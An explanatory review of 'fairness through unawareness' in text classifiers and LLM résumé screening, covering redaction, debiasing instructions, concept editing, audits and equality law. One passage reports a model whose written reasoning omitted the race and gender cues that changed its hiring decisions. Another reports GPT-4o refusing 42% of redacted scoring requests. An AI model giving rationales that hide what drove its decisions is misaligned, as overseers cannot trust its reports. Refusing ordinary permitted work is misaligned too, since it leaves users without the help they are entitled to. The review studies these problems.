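| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Country, Super User | 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Country, English | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

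The method worked well for country on three of the sites but hardly at all on the English site. It did little for gender, and on Stack Overflow it slightly widened a previously negligible gap. Even the labels barely helped with gender, and they were guesses based on display names.

The comparison with labels is also uneven, because Shao and colleagues removed 50 directions when they used self-descriptions but far fewer when they used labels. A label with only a few values can supply only a few directions. Removing more directions also reduced accuracy more. With self-descriptions, accuracy for country on the Mathematics site fell from 61.0% to 57.1%. Chance was 50%, so the classifier lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. With labels, accuracy fell only to 60.9%. Removing 50 random directions changed the gaps much less in most cases, which suggests that the self-descriptions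 did identify relevant directions.

The method can fail completely if people don't write about the attribute. Shao and colleagues describe a representation that contains both the attribute and the content of the self-description, where the two are unrelated. Removing everything connected with the self-description then leaves the attribute untouched. A developer could not detect this without labels, so checking the result still requires some labelled examples. A smaller gap in predictions also doesn't prove that the attribute can't be recovered. To test that, the developer would have to train a new model to guess the attribute.

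### Word deletion compared with projection

Greco and colleagues compared word deletion with iterative nullspace projection on biographies of the kind De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected. For each of several occupations, they trained a BERT classifier to decide whether a person was in that occupation, then tried to remove the classifier's reliance on gendered words. Each F1 score below is the average of the score for people in the occupation and the score for everyone else. The number in brackets is how many of the 400 most influential words concerned gender.

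| Occupation | Original classifier | Gendered words deleted | Nullspace projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.939 (11) | 0.932 (2) | 0.762 (2) |
| Attorney | 0.943 (2) | 0.942 (0) | 0.702 (1) |
| Journalist | 0.886 (3) | 0.887 (2) | 0.528 (1) |
| Physician | 0.936 (2) | 0.939 (0) | 0.823 (0) |

Deleting words reduced the number of influential gendered words about as much as projection did, with almost no loss of F1. Projection lowered F1 by 11 to 36 points, although Greco and colleagues give the average loss as 10% in their text. It left the journalist classifier close to useless, since a classifier that never answered "journalist" would score just under 0.5. Entropy-based attention regularisation, which needs no word list, also kept F1 at 0.932 for nurses but left four influential gendered words.

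The comparison is unfair to projection, however. Greco and colleagues retrained all of BERT for each occupation when they tested word deletion. For projection, they followed the method's original instructions, freezing BERT before it had learned anything about occupations and training only a final layer on top. A frozen BERT would probably have scored lower even without the projection, and they did not report that score, so the table can't show how much of the loss comes from removing gender.

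The numbers in brackets also measure only what word deletion is designed to change. Projection is meant to prevent gender from being recovered from the representation, but Greco and colleagues did not test whether either method did that. A classifier trained without gendered words can do very well on their count even though the remaining text still reveals gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a model could correctly guess gender from scrubbed biographies about two-thirds of the time.

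## Applying the standard to large language models used as classifiers

An employer can turn a general language model into a classifier by sending it a job advert, a résumé and an instruction such as "Answer yes if we should interview this candidate". Nobody trains the model for the task, so the employer has no set of past decisions to clean. The model's associations with names and schools come from its developer's training text, which the employer can't change. Wang and colleagues describe unawareness as covering training as well as decisions. No general language model could meet that version, because its training text is full of references to race, sex and religion, so the employer can apply the standard only to the decision itself.

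There are at least four ways to try applying this standard to a large language model used as a classifier. One of them, telling the model in words what to ignore, was not available with earlier classifiers.

| Option | What the deciding model receives | Unaware in the original sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Redact the text first | Only the redacted case | Yes, for the details removed |
| Instruct the model to ignore the attribute | The full case | No, the instruction only asks for it |
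| Have the model consult a redacted copy | The full case, plus an answer based on the redacted one | Only if that answer is final |
| Edit the model's internal state | The full case, with part of its representation overwritten | No, but the edit limits what the model can use |

### Redacting the text first

Redaction is masking applied to a prompt. The decision can depend only on what remains, whatever the model knows about names.

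*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested redaction and an instruction on the same material. The researchers presented 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format under 12 male and 12 female names, and five models scored each candidate from 1 to 10. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. In a separate analysis of redaction, the female advantage was 0.139 points with names visible, and replacing the name with a placeholder reduced it by 0.135 points. A large reduction was almost inevitable, since the placeholder made the male and female versions identical. Identical prompts still received different scores in 17% of pairs, although the researchers had set the models to give the most repeatable answers.

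GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused 42% of requests in which the placeholder replaced the name, so the researchers had to exclude it from the redaction results. The redaction program, OpenAI's Privacy Filter, found every name, but each name was in a fixed line of the prompt. The program often missed names in Walia and colleagues' police reports.

A model can still find cues to a person's background when names and languages are hidden. *Beyond the Name* used 620 résumés that listed English as the only language and differed only in a short passage about community activities and interests. Language models identified the intended ethnic or cultural background 76% of the time. They always identified it from the most explicit cues, but their success rate with subtle cues ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. An employer could delete the whole passage, but would also lose any relevant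 experience in it.

### Instructing the model to disregard the attribute

Early results for instructions were encouraging. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model, on 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa. The 9,450 prompts varied the person's age, race and gender. Without any instruction, the model favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60.

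The researchers then added statements to the prompts. One explained that the full profile was there because of a technical quirk, said it was "NOT legal to take into account ANY protected characteristics", and asked the model to decide as if it had seen a redacted profile. This reduced the average difference between groups to about 0.15 logits, enough to move a 50% chance of "yes" to 54%. The new decisions correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so the model was not giving everyone the same answer.

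Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that the success of instructions against bias depended on short, simple prompts. They tested four such instructions on models given real résumés with names that suggested different races and genders. With little other context, the differences in interview rates were close to zero. They then added a company's name, location and culture description from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap between Black and white candidates for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

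In Hoffstedde and colleagues' experiment, an instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender changed the female advantage by only 0.023 points, which was not statistically significant. They tested one wording, so another might work better. But an employer can't tell from the wording whether an instruction will work, and an instruction that works in one prompt may not work in another.

Even when an instruction narrows the gap between groups, the decisions may not resemble blind ones. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) adapted 65 of the earlier decision scenarios and compared each model's answer about a person of stated race and gender with its answer to the same case without those details. The table gives the average distance between the two answers in logits, where a larger distance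 means a less blind decision.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know race and gender | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only a redacted version shown later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The request to imagine not knowing, which closely resembles the one that had seemed to work for Claude 2.0, moved them the furthest. A shift of 9.24 logits can turn a 1% chance of "yes" into 99%. A shift of about that size would often matter less, because moving from 5 to 14 logits only makes a near-certain "yes" more certain.

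The gap between groups and the distance from the blind answer can move in opposite directions. Suppose the blind answer to a case is 0 logits, and without an instruction the model gives 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The gap is 2 and the distance is 1. If an instruction changes both answers to 4, the gap disappears but the distance rises to 4. The model now treats women and men alike, as the pairwise version of unawareness requires, but the chance of a "yes" is 98% when the file mentions gender and 50% when it doesn't. Tamkin and colleagues' correlation would not reveal such a shift, because adding the same amount to every answer doesn't change a correlation.

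Christian and Mazor found a similar result when they put the redacted version in the same conversation. Race and gender no longer had a statistically significant effect, but the answers were still far from the blind ones. With the other three instructions, both models continued to favour Black people. Some individual biases also changed direction. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 had favoured men by 0.67 logits, but it disfavoured them by 1.95 when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender.

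Instructions to avoid bias can also make factual answers worse. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) reports that such instructions led models to reverse correct answers when the question concerned a real difference between groups.

### Consulting a redacted copy

A model can't remove part of its prompt, but a program can send a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of the same model. Christian and Mazor call this self-blinding. They gave each model a tool for querying a copy that had no access to the original conversation. The model could read the copy's reply before answering.

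The models did not use the tool reliably. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never used it. Their redactions were also incomplete. GPT-4.1 never explicitly stated the person's race or gender in its redacted queries, but when told to ignore these attributes, it left gendered pronouns in 33% of the queries it wrote. Qwen left them in 78%.

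The results were much better when the researchers gave the models the copy's answer to a properly redacted case. Both models usually repeated that answer. Their decisions were closer to the blind ones than they were with no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

This is weaker than redaction, because the model that gives the final answer has seen the full case and can depart from the copy's answer. In another experiment, the models judged disputes in which the user was one of the parties, and the copy didn't know which one. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy's answer favoured the user, but only 76% when it didn't. An employer can close this gap by making the copy's answer final, but the procedure is then just redaction. One advantage of letting the first model decide is that an auditor can read the redacted prompt and see when the final decision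 differed from the blind one. The procedure also requires an extra model call for each case.

### Editing the model's internal state

Karvonen and Marks tried to prevent the model from using race and gender, which both remained in the prompt. Their method, affine concept editing, is related to the linear erasure methods used on older classifiers, but it works while the model reads the prompt and produces its answer.

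At each layer of the model, they averaged the internal states for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. They took the difference between the averages, divided each number in it by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction $u$ associated with race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. If $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the two groups' averages, the midpoint between the groups along $u$ is

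$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(u^{T}r_+ + u^{T}r_-\right),$$

and for a single attribute the edit replaces each internal state $v$ with

$$v' = v - (u^{T}v - b)\,u.$$

After this change, $u^{T}v' = b$ for every text, where $b$ is the midpoint between the groups' averages along $u$. For example, if the groups average 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2, and a state at 3.4 moves back by 1.4. The method uses the midpoint because setting the value to zero severely damaged some models.

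They found the directions using short synthetic scenarios, then tested the edit on real résumés with realistic company details. The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. They also tested a proxy for race that ordinary redaction might leave in, by adding college alumni network membership to anonymous résumés. Two of the colleges were historically Black, Howard and Morehouse, and two were mostly white, Georgetown and Emory. The unedited models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of that advantage. Colleges differ in more than race, but the edit used a race direction found in unrelated texts, so its success suggests that race was part of the cause.

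The edit did little damage to general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for two of the four models, by 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. But to make the edit, the employer needs access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers. The study covered only Black and white candidates, and only men and women. Like other linear methods, the edit may leave nonlinear traces of race and gender, so the employer still has to test the model's decisions.

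In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) give a reason to be cautious about removing race from a model's internal state. They asked Llama 3 70B to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". A model without a preference would pair "black" with the negative word half the time. The base model did so 64% of the time, and the version further trained to be helpful and harmless did so 91% of the time. The further-trained model almost always disagreed with such associations when asked about them directly.

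To find out why, Sun and colleagues examined the smaller Llama 3 8B. In these word-pairing prompts, the further-trained version represented "black" and "white" mainly as colours. They suggest that safety training takes effect only when the model represents the words as referring to race. To test this, they inserted internal states from a prompt that was plainly about race, and the rate of negative pairings fell from 97% to 71%. Training the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial reduced the rate to 42%.

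Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by removing information about race, while Sun and colleagues reduced it by adding such information. The results are compatible because the biases differed. The hiring models favoured Black candidates, apparently after detecting their race, so hiding race removed the preference. In the word-pairing task, the model seemed not to detect that race was at issue. That task also differs greatly from hiring. When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake", the 70B model's rate of biased pairings was 38.5%, below the neutral 50%. Their result is therefore weak evidence about résumés with names, but it shows that a model can become more biased while being less aware of race.

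### Why résumé audits disagree

Audits from 2025 and 2026 disagree about which groups language models favour, partly because they tested models of different ages. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite candidates to a phone interview for American entry-level jobs. For race, each model was given 24,024 pairs of profiles identical except for the name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points and male names by 1.9. No later model significantly favoured white or male names. Many favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, or female names, by up to 5.8, while GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender. GPT-3.5 was the only model from before 2024, so the evidence for a change between generations depends on a single older model.

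Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a gender difference in the opposite direction. They made female and male versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, including GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model, to estimate each candidate's salary. On average, every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

The versions differed in adjectives as well as names, with words such as "decisive" in the men's résumés and "empathetic" in the women's. When the researchers used the same adjectives in both versions of 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. The adjectives therefore explain only part of the gap.

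The result probably also depends on what the model is asked. A DeepSeek model in Gao and colleagues' audit favoured women for interviews by 2.1 points, but one in Keita and colleagues' audit estimated higher salaries for men. The two may be different versions. A salary estimate may reflect what the model has learned about actual pay, including existing pay gaps, while an interview question is about what the employer should do.

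In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) removed names from résumés for jobs in Singapore and tested 18 models on them, using languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest ethnicity and gender. Résumés suggesting Chinese and Caucasian men generally ranked highest, and those suggesting Malay and Indian candidates lowest. Some of these details, such as membership of a robotics club, could reasonably count as evidence of skill. But four models also preferred the Chinese-associated version most often when only the stated language differed, and none of the job descriptions required a particular language.

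An audit's measure of preference can make a tiny difference look large. Tan and colleagues measured, among other things, how often a group's résumés received the top score for a job, so a single point could determine the result. *Beyond the Name* found average differences of less than 0.13 points out of 100 between minority candidates and their Anglo counterparts. When it forced models to choose between two résumés, other groups appeared to be selected only 0.39 times as often as Anglo candidates. The models mostly chose whichever résumé came first, and when the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models chose a tie in at least 94% of comparisons. Tan and colleagues allowed ties in their comparisons, so forced choices can't explain their results.

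The job advert can also affect the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that six models gave women lower scores when the advert used "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness. Communal language partly reversed the effect. The main cause was an explicit label for the candidate's group, which redaction could easily remove.

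Random variation can hide a bias in newer models. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found no significant effect of race or gender on hiring scores or ranks from two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. But the estimated effects for GPT-6 Luna were about as large as those for another model, JEV, whose scores varied only an eighth as much between runs. For JEV, stating that a candidate was Asian had a negligible effect, while an Asian name lowered the score by 0.11 points relative to a white name. Removing only explicit statements of ethnicity would not have removed that effect.

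Because so many factors influence the results, an employer can't tell from a published audit which way its own system is biased. The employer has to test the model, prompt and adverts it uses, and repeat each case often enough to distinguish a bias from random variation.

### Rationales that omit the attribute

Asking the model to explain each decision and checking that the explanation doesn't mention race or gender is a poor test of whether the model used them. Almost any résumé contains strengths that could justify an interview and weaknesses that could justify a rejection, so the model can write a plausible explanation for either decision without mentioning what caused it.

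Karvonen and Marks measured this with a version of Claude 4 Sonnet trained to reason in writing before answering. In one hiring scenario, the model recommended interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often for Black candidates than for white ones, and for women than for men. They examined the 63 résumés for which changing the demographic signal changed the decision, and the model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender as a factor for any of them. Some of those changes may have been random, but random changes would not consistently favour the same groups.

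Asking models to explain their decisions doesn't reliably make those decisions fairer either. Tan and colleagues had models write a two- or three-sentence explanation before giving a verdict. The average gap between the most and least favoured groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in direct comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in shortlisting, although it narrowed for some models.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tests models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions by changing one detail at a time. The aim is to find details that significantly affect the decision but rarely appear in the model's reasoning. The reasoning shows only whether the model disclosed a detail's influence, so the test detects that influence by changing the detail.

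## When a text classifier may or should use protected attributes

Greco and colleagues allow a classifier to use protected words when the task makes this necessary, but they give no test of necessity. Users of NLPGuard decide for themselves when they choose which categories of protected words to remove. Each exemption covers a whole category, so a developer who leaves in religious terms to help a filter recognise attacks on Muslims also lets it react to the word "Muslim" in a comment about a wedding.

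One possible test is to remove the words that name a group and see whether accuracy falls, but this shows only that the words help prediction. Gender helps predict occupation, for example, because most nurses are women. Balkır and colleagues point out that such correlations come from real conditions in society, not from a badly chosen sample, so better data won't remove them. Someone still has to decide whether the classifier should reproduce them. A stricter test is whether two texts that differ only in the group they name could deserve different outputs, given the purpose of the task. If no such pair exists, the classifier doesn't need to use the group a text names.

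### Texts that deserve different scores

Asymmetric counterfactuals of this kind occur in comment moderation. Garg and colleagues explain that people on internet forums often use "gay" as an insult, so "That's so gay" is more likely to be toxic than "That's so straight". A filter that has to give both sentences the same score will either miss the insult or flag the harmless remark. Changing "black power" to "white power" can also turn a harmless comment into a toxic one.

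To find out how much this matters, Garg and colleagues compared their original toxicity classifier with one trained using strong logit pairing, which penalises changes in score when group names are swapped. Among test comments that named a group, the original classifier caught 83 toxic ones that the retrained one missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. The retrained classifier was right and the original wrong in another 20 cases, none of which had an asymmetric counterfactual.

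The need to distinguish between groups therefore explains about a third of the missed comments. The same researcher judged that the other 56 did not depend on which group they named, so a better classifier could have caught them while treating all groups alike. These figures are based on one person's reading of 103 comments.

Writing an exception into the training is also difficult. Garg and colleagues reasoned that swapping the group in a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic, so they applied the penalty only to harmless comments. But the classifier largely stopped distinguishing between groups in toxic comments too, where the average change in score after a swap fell from 0.241 to 0.029. This happened because training had made the classifier's representations of the group names nearly identical, and the classifier used them for every comment.

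### Tasks about protected groups

Some tasks are impossible without the protected attribute. Suppose an equality agency uses a classifier to send complaints to specialist teams. "My manager won't promote women" and "My manager won't promote Muslims" should go to different teams, but masking the group names would make them identical. A classifier that identifies which group a hateful comment attacks also needs the group names.

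The agency can limit the exception to the output that needs it. It could run one classifier on the full complaint to choose a team, and another on a copy with group names masked to rate the complaint's urgency. The second classifier then can't use those names to rank one group's complaints above another's.

Whether urgency or harm should depend on the group is a matter of values. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* holds that assuming a Muslim person is a terrorist does more harm than assuming the same of an atheist, because the first assumption matches a stereotype. The paper adds that moderators need to know how harmful a comment is because they usually have to decide how far to escalate it, not only whether to remove it. Someone who thinks every group deserves the same protection from the same insult could accept the agency's first classifier and still reject this ranking of harms.

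### Whether blindness makes decisions worse

The wider objection to unawareness is that it can make decisions less accurate and less equal. Nyarko and colleagues give the example of tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Tools that ignore gender overestimate the risk for women, which could keep more women in jail before trial.

*Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2018 paper by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, argues that a decision-maker who cares about fairness should still want the most accurate predictions available, even if they use race. Concern for fairness should affect how the predictions are used, for instance through a different cut-off for each group. The paper tested this with data on American college students. According to a passage quoted in Phenomenal World's *VISIBLE CONSTRAINT*, including race improved the predicted grades of the students admitted and could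 also increase the share who were black.

If expensive coaching raises test scores in one group without improving later grades, a formula that ignores group membership underrates applicants from the other group. The insurer who judges drivers by their liking for red cars makes the same kind of mistake. A formula that includes group membership can correct this, so the university admits better students and more of them from the group without coaching.

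This argument depends on the outcome being a fair measure. If teachers mark one group's work unfairly, a formula that includes group membership will reproduce the discrimination, as in Kusner and colleagues' university example. The university must then correct for the discrimination when it sets the cut-offs, which requires knowing how large it is.

Some developers use the protected attribute only during training, to narrow the gap in selection rates, and keep the finished classifier blind to it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show how this can go wrong. In their simulated hiring data, employers had hired based on experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women five, and women had longer hair. A classifier trained this way nearly equalised hiring rates by rewarding long hair. It rejected several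 short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the employers would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with less experience.

They found the same effect in the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at almost equal rates, so the researchers simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. They then trained an ordinary classifier and one designed to narrow the gap in admission rates between men and women. The second classifier rejected 43 test applicants whom the first would have admitted. Five of them were women whose other details resembled men's. These details were a weak predictor of gender, with an AUC of 0.59, but that was enough to produce the effect.

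A text classifier can use many more such details. Suppose an employer selects applicants who score at least 0.50, and two women score 0.48 and 0.42. If the employer lowers the cut-off for women to 0.45, it selects the stronger candidate. If the employer instead trains a blind classifier to select more women, the classifier may learn to add 0.10 to the score of any applicant who mentions a women's college. If only the weaker candidate mentions one, her score rises to 0.52 and the employer selects her instead of the stronger candidate.

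Lipton and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Once a decision-maker has fixed the share to select from each group, accuracy is highest when they select the most promising members of each. A separate cut-off for each group achieves this, and a classifier that doesn't use group membership can at best match it. On the admissions data, the blind method could not raise women's selection rate above 77.6% of men's. Separate cut-offs could make the two rates about equal, with accuracy less than 1% below the blind method's.

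The proof assumes that the decision-maker knows the true probabilities, which nobody does in practice. It also counts against blindness only when blindness is combined with a target for group selection rates. An employer who accepts whatever selection rates result has no reason to reward long hair. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) draws the broader lesson that closing a measured gap without considering what caused it can make an injustice worse.

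### Recognising differences between groups

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* argues that fair treatment sometimes requires a model to recognise that groups differ. It classifies 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models as rewarding identical treatment. It introduces a benchmark of 16,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the rest. For example, a shop bans headwear, and the model has to say which item the shop could forbid an interviewee to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the baseball cap, because American law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice.

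Let $A$ be the number of questions on which a model correctly picks out a group, $B$ the number on which it picks the wrong one, and $C$ the number on which it sees no difference although there is one. Let $W$ be the number on which it distinguishes between groups that it should treat alike. The two scores are

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{A+B+C}, \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A+W}.$$

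A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 for difference awareness. A model that picks the right group whenever there is one, but also picks a group whenever there isn't, scores 1 for difference awareness and 0.5 for contextual awareness.

The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two older fairness tests but rarely reached 0.75 on either new score, difference awareness or contextual awareness. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness. Prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

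Half of the benchmark concerns facts, such as which religious groups face persecution in a given country, and a model that ignores group differences makes factual errors on it. The other half depends on values. One set of questions asks whether there should be extra efforts to recruit black or white Americans into an occupation. When black Americans are underrepresented in the occupation, the benchmark counts "neither" as wrong, although a supporter of unawareness would give that answer on principle. The paper acknowledges that people may disagree with its values and lets users choose which sets to apply. A low score on the value questions shows that a model treats groups alike, which is not necessarily a mistake.

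Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, gave the value-based half of the benchmark to ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026. They also tried asking in two steps, where the model first had to state whether group membership was relevant and then answer the question. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna gave the answer the benchmark counts as correct. The figures for equal treatment are calculated from the published accuracy.

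| Subject | Asked directly, group matters | Asked directly, equal treatment is right | Two steps, group matters | Two steps, equal treatment is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% | 97% | 42% | 96% |
| Harmful phrases | 27% | 92% | 44% | 94% |
| Affirmative action | 77% | 44% | 90% | 14% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 96% | 56% | 65% |

When asked directly, the model usually treated groups alike, except on affirmative action. Using two steps helped with the first two subjects. On affirmative action, the model classified group membership as relevant in 97% of questions, although it is relevant in only half according to the benchmark, and then rarely treated groups alike.

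When Zhang and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to the first step, it got 92% of the affirmative action questions right when the group mattered and 80% when it didn't. The model could apply an exception fairly well once it was told when the exception applied. This favours having people define the necessary uses in advance over asking a model to recognise them case by case. The advantage didn't extend to harmful phrases, where the model did about equally well whether it was given the correct answer to the first step or the opposite one.

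### The case for unawareness

Supporters of unawareness can accept that ignoring protected attributes sometimes reduces accuracy and still object to using them. Suppose an employer sets the cut-off at 0.45 for women and 0.50 for men. A man who scores 0.47 doesn't get a job he would have got as a woman. Telling him that the groups now have equal selection rates doesn't answer his complaint, because he applied as an individual. Lipton and colleagues concede that people may see such adjustments as discrimination. They mention Asian students in American higher education, who are overrepresented and also face discrimination, so it is unclear which way an adjustment should go.

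One reply is that proxies already produce unequal treatment, only less visibly. The short-haired women in the simulation lost their jobs because they resembled men. But a supporter of unawareness can agree that this is a reason to stop pursuing equal selection rates through proxies.

Supporters may also distrust whoever makes the adjustments. Once an organisation may use race for good purposes, outsiders have to judge its purposes and the size of its adjustments, whereas a ban requires no such judgement. The weakness of this argument is that a ban on explicit use does little to restrain someone who wants to discriminate. If the other features $x$ fully reveal the protected attribute $z$, so that $z = g(x)$ for some function $g$, then any rule $f(x,z)$ can be rewritten as

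$$\tilde{f}(x) = f(x, g(x)),$$

which gives the same decisions without taking $z$ as an input. Texts often come close to this condition. Separate cut-offs at least put the adjustment in the open, as two numbers that people can debate.

Unawareness is also easier to check than most alternatives. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* gives this as one reason unawareness is popular, since a tester can change the group and see whether the output changes without studying the history of discrimination. The paper treats ignoring that history as a flaw, because it may justify a difference. A supporter could reply that people disagree about which differences history justifies, so a simple rule at least limits how far developers can impose their own view. For text, though, the rule is simple only for listed words and becomes much harder to check once it covers dialect, topic and style.

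Public opinion partly supports unawareness. When Nyarko and colleagues asked people why they preferred blind tools for predicting reoffending, many used moral language and hardly any mentioned outcomes. But when respondents had to choose between two explanations, a sizeable minority said they were mainly concerned with keeping disadvantaged groups from falling further behind. This minority accounted for much of the shift in opinion after people read that blinding might lead to more black or female defendants being detained. Others seem to object to classifying people at all. Nyarko and colleagues also describe a survey by Harrison and others in which people generally preferred a blind algorithm even when it led to unequal outcomes, but were divided when the alternative equalised false alarms. None of these questions concerned text, and many people may not realise that a protected attribute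 can still be inferred from a text after a few words are removed.

### What the law asks

Unawareness is mainly meant to satisfy the legal rules on using protected attributes, not those on unequal effects, and it may not be enough to satisfy even the rules on use.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat people differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lipton and colleagues note that this ban on disparate treatment also covers deliberate discrimination through a proxy, such as the literacy tests once used to stop black citizens voting. The ban has exceptions. For example, a synagogue hiring a director to plan its policies may restrict its search to Jewish candidates. A 1991 addition to Title VII forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment-related tests. An American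 employer therefore can't simply adopt the separate cut-offs that Lipton and colleagues found most accurate.

Public bodies that classify people by race must show that this serves a compelling interest and that the policy is narrowly tailored to it. In 2021, Nyarko and colleagues gave university admissions as the leading example of a lawful use. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023, so that example no longer holds.

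The federal government has also retreated from enforcing the rules on effects. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The order can't repeal Title VII, which still allows workers to sue over disparate impact. An employer whose blind classifier rejects far more women than men is therefore less likely to face a federal investigation but can still face a lawsuit.

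It is less clear whether a developer may use race to find and remove bias. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim (2022) points out that reducing bias requires developers to take protected attributes into account, and asks whether doing so to prevent bias against black people discriminates against white people. Some scholars assume that it does and try to justify it as affirmative action. But Kim thinks a court should first ask whether the particular method discriminates at all. For example, adding points for race changes people's results, but measuring error rates by race does not.

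Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, with few exceptions, such as age, an employer can't justify direct discrimination by pointing to a good purpose. A neutral rule that disadvantages one group, which would otherwise be indirect discrimination, is lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

British courts can find direct discrimination in a rule that doesn't name the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay and his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the rule mentioned only pension age. A text classifier that relied on an equally exact proxy could face the same objection, even if its developer had removed every word for "man" and "woman".

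The Equality Act sometimes requires an employer to take account of a protected characteristic. Employers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, such as allowing for a gap in employment caused by illness. A résumé screener that receives no information about disability cannot distinguish such a gap from any other, so the employer needs some other way to make the adjustment.

### Auditing without the attribute

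The personal data an audit needs depends on which version of the standard it checks. An auditor can test whether a toxicity filter treats "gay" and "straight" alike by swapping the words, without knowing anything about the authors. But the auditor needs to know the sexual orientation of at least some authors to find out whether the filter removes more comments by gay authors, or whether another model could recognise those authors from their style. The organisation may have chosen not to collect this information.

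Some auditors guess the attribute from names, addresses or writing. Wang and colleagues warn that a weak proxy can make bias look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a classifier selects 50% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size, and the auditor assigns 20% of people to the wrong group at random. The measured rates are $0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 40 = 48\%$ and $0.8 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 50 = 42\%$, so the auditor measures a gap of six points when the true gap is ten.

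Errors in guessing a protected attribute from text are unlikely to be random. If the auditor identifies women by words that the classifier also penalises, the auditor will count the women who use those words as women and many other women as men. The measured gap may then be larger than the real one. Guessing also raises ethical concerns. Balkır and colleagues mention privacy, the lack of meaningful consent, and the risk of overlooking people who belong to several groups at once.

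European data protection law makes it harder to collect real data on some protected attributes. The General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religious belief, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on this list, so an audit for sex bias faces fewer obstacles than one for racial bias. In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 includes an exception for monitoring equality, which covers ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but an organisation relying on it may not use the data to make decisions about particular people.

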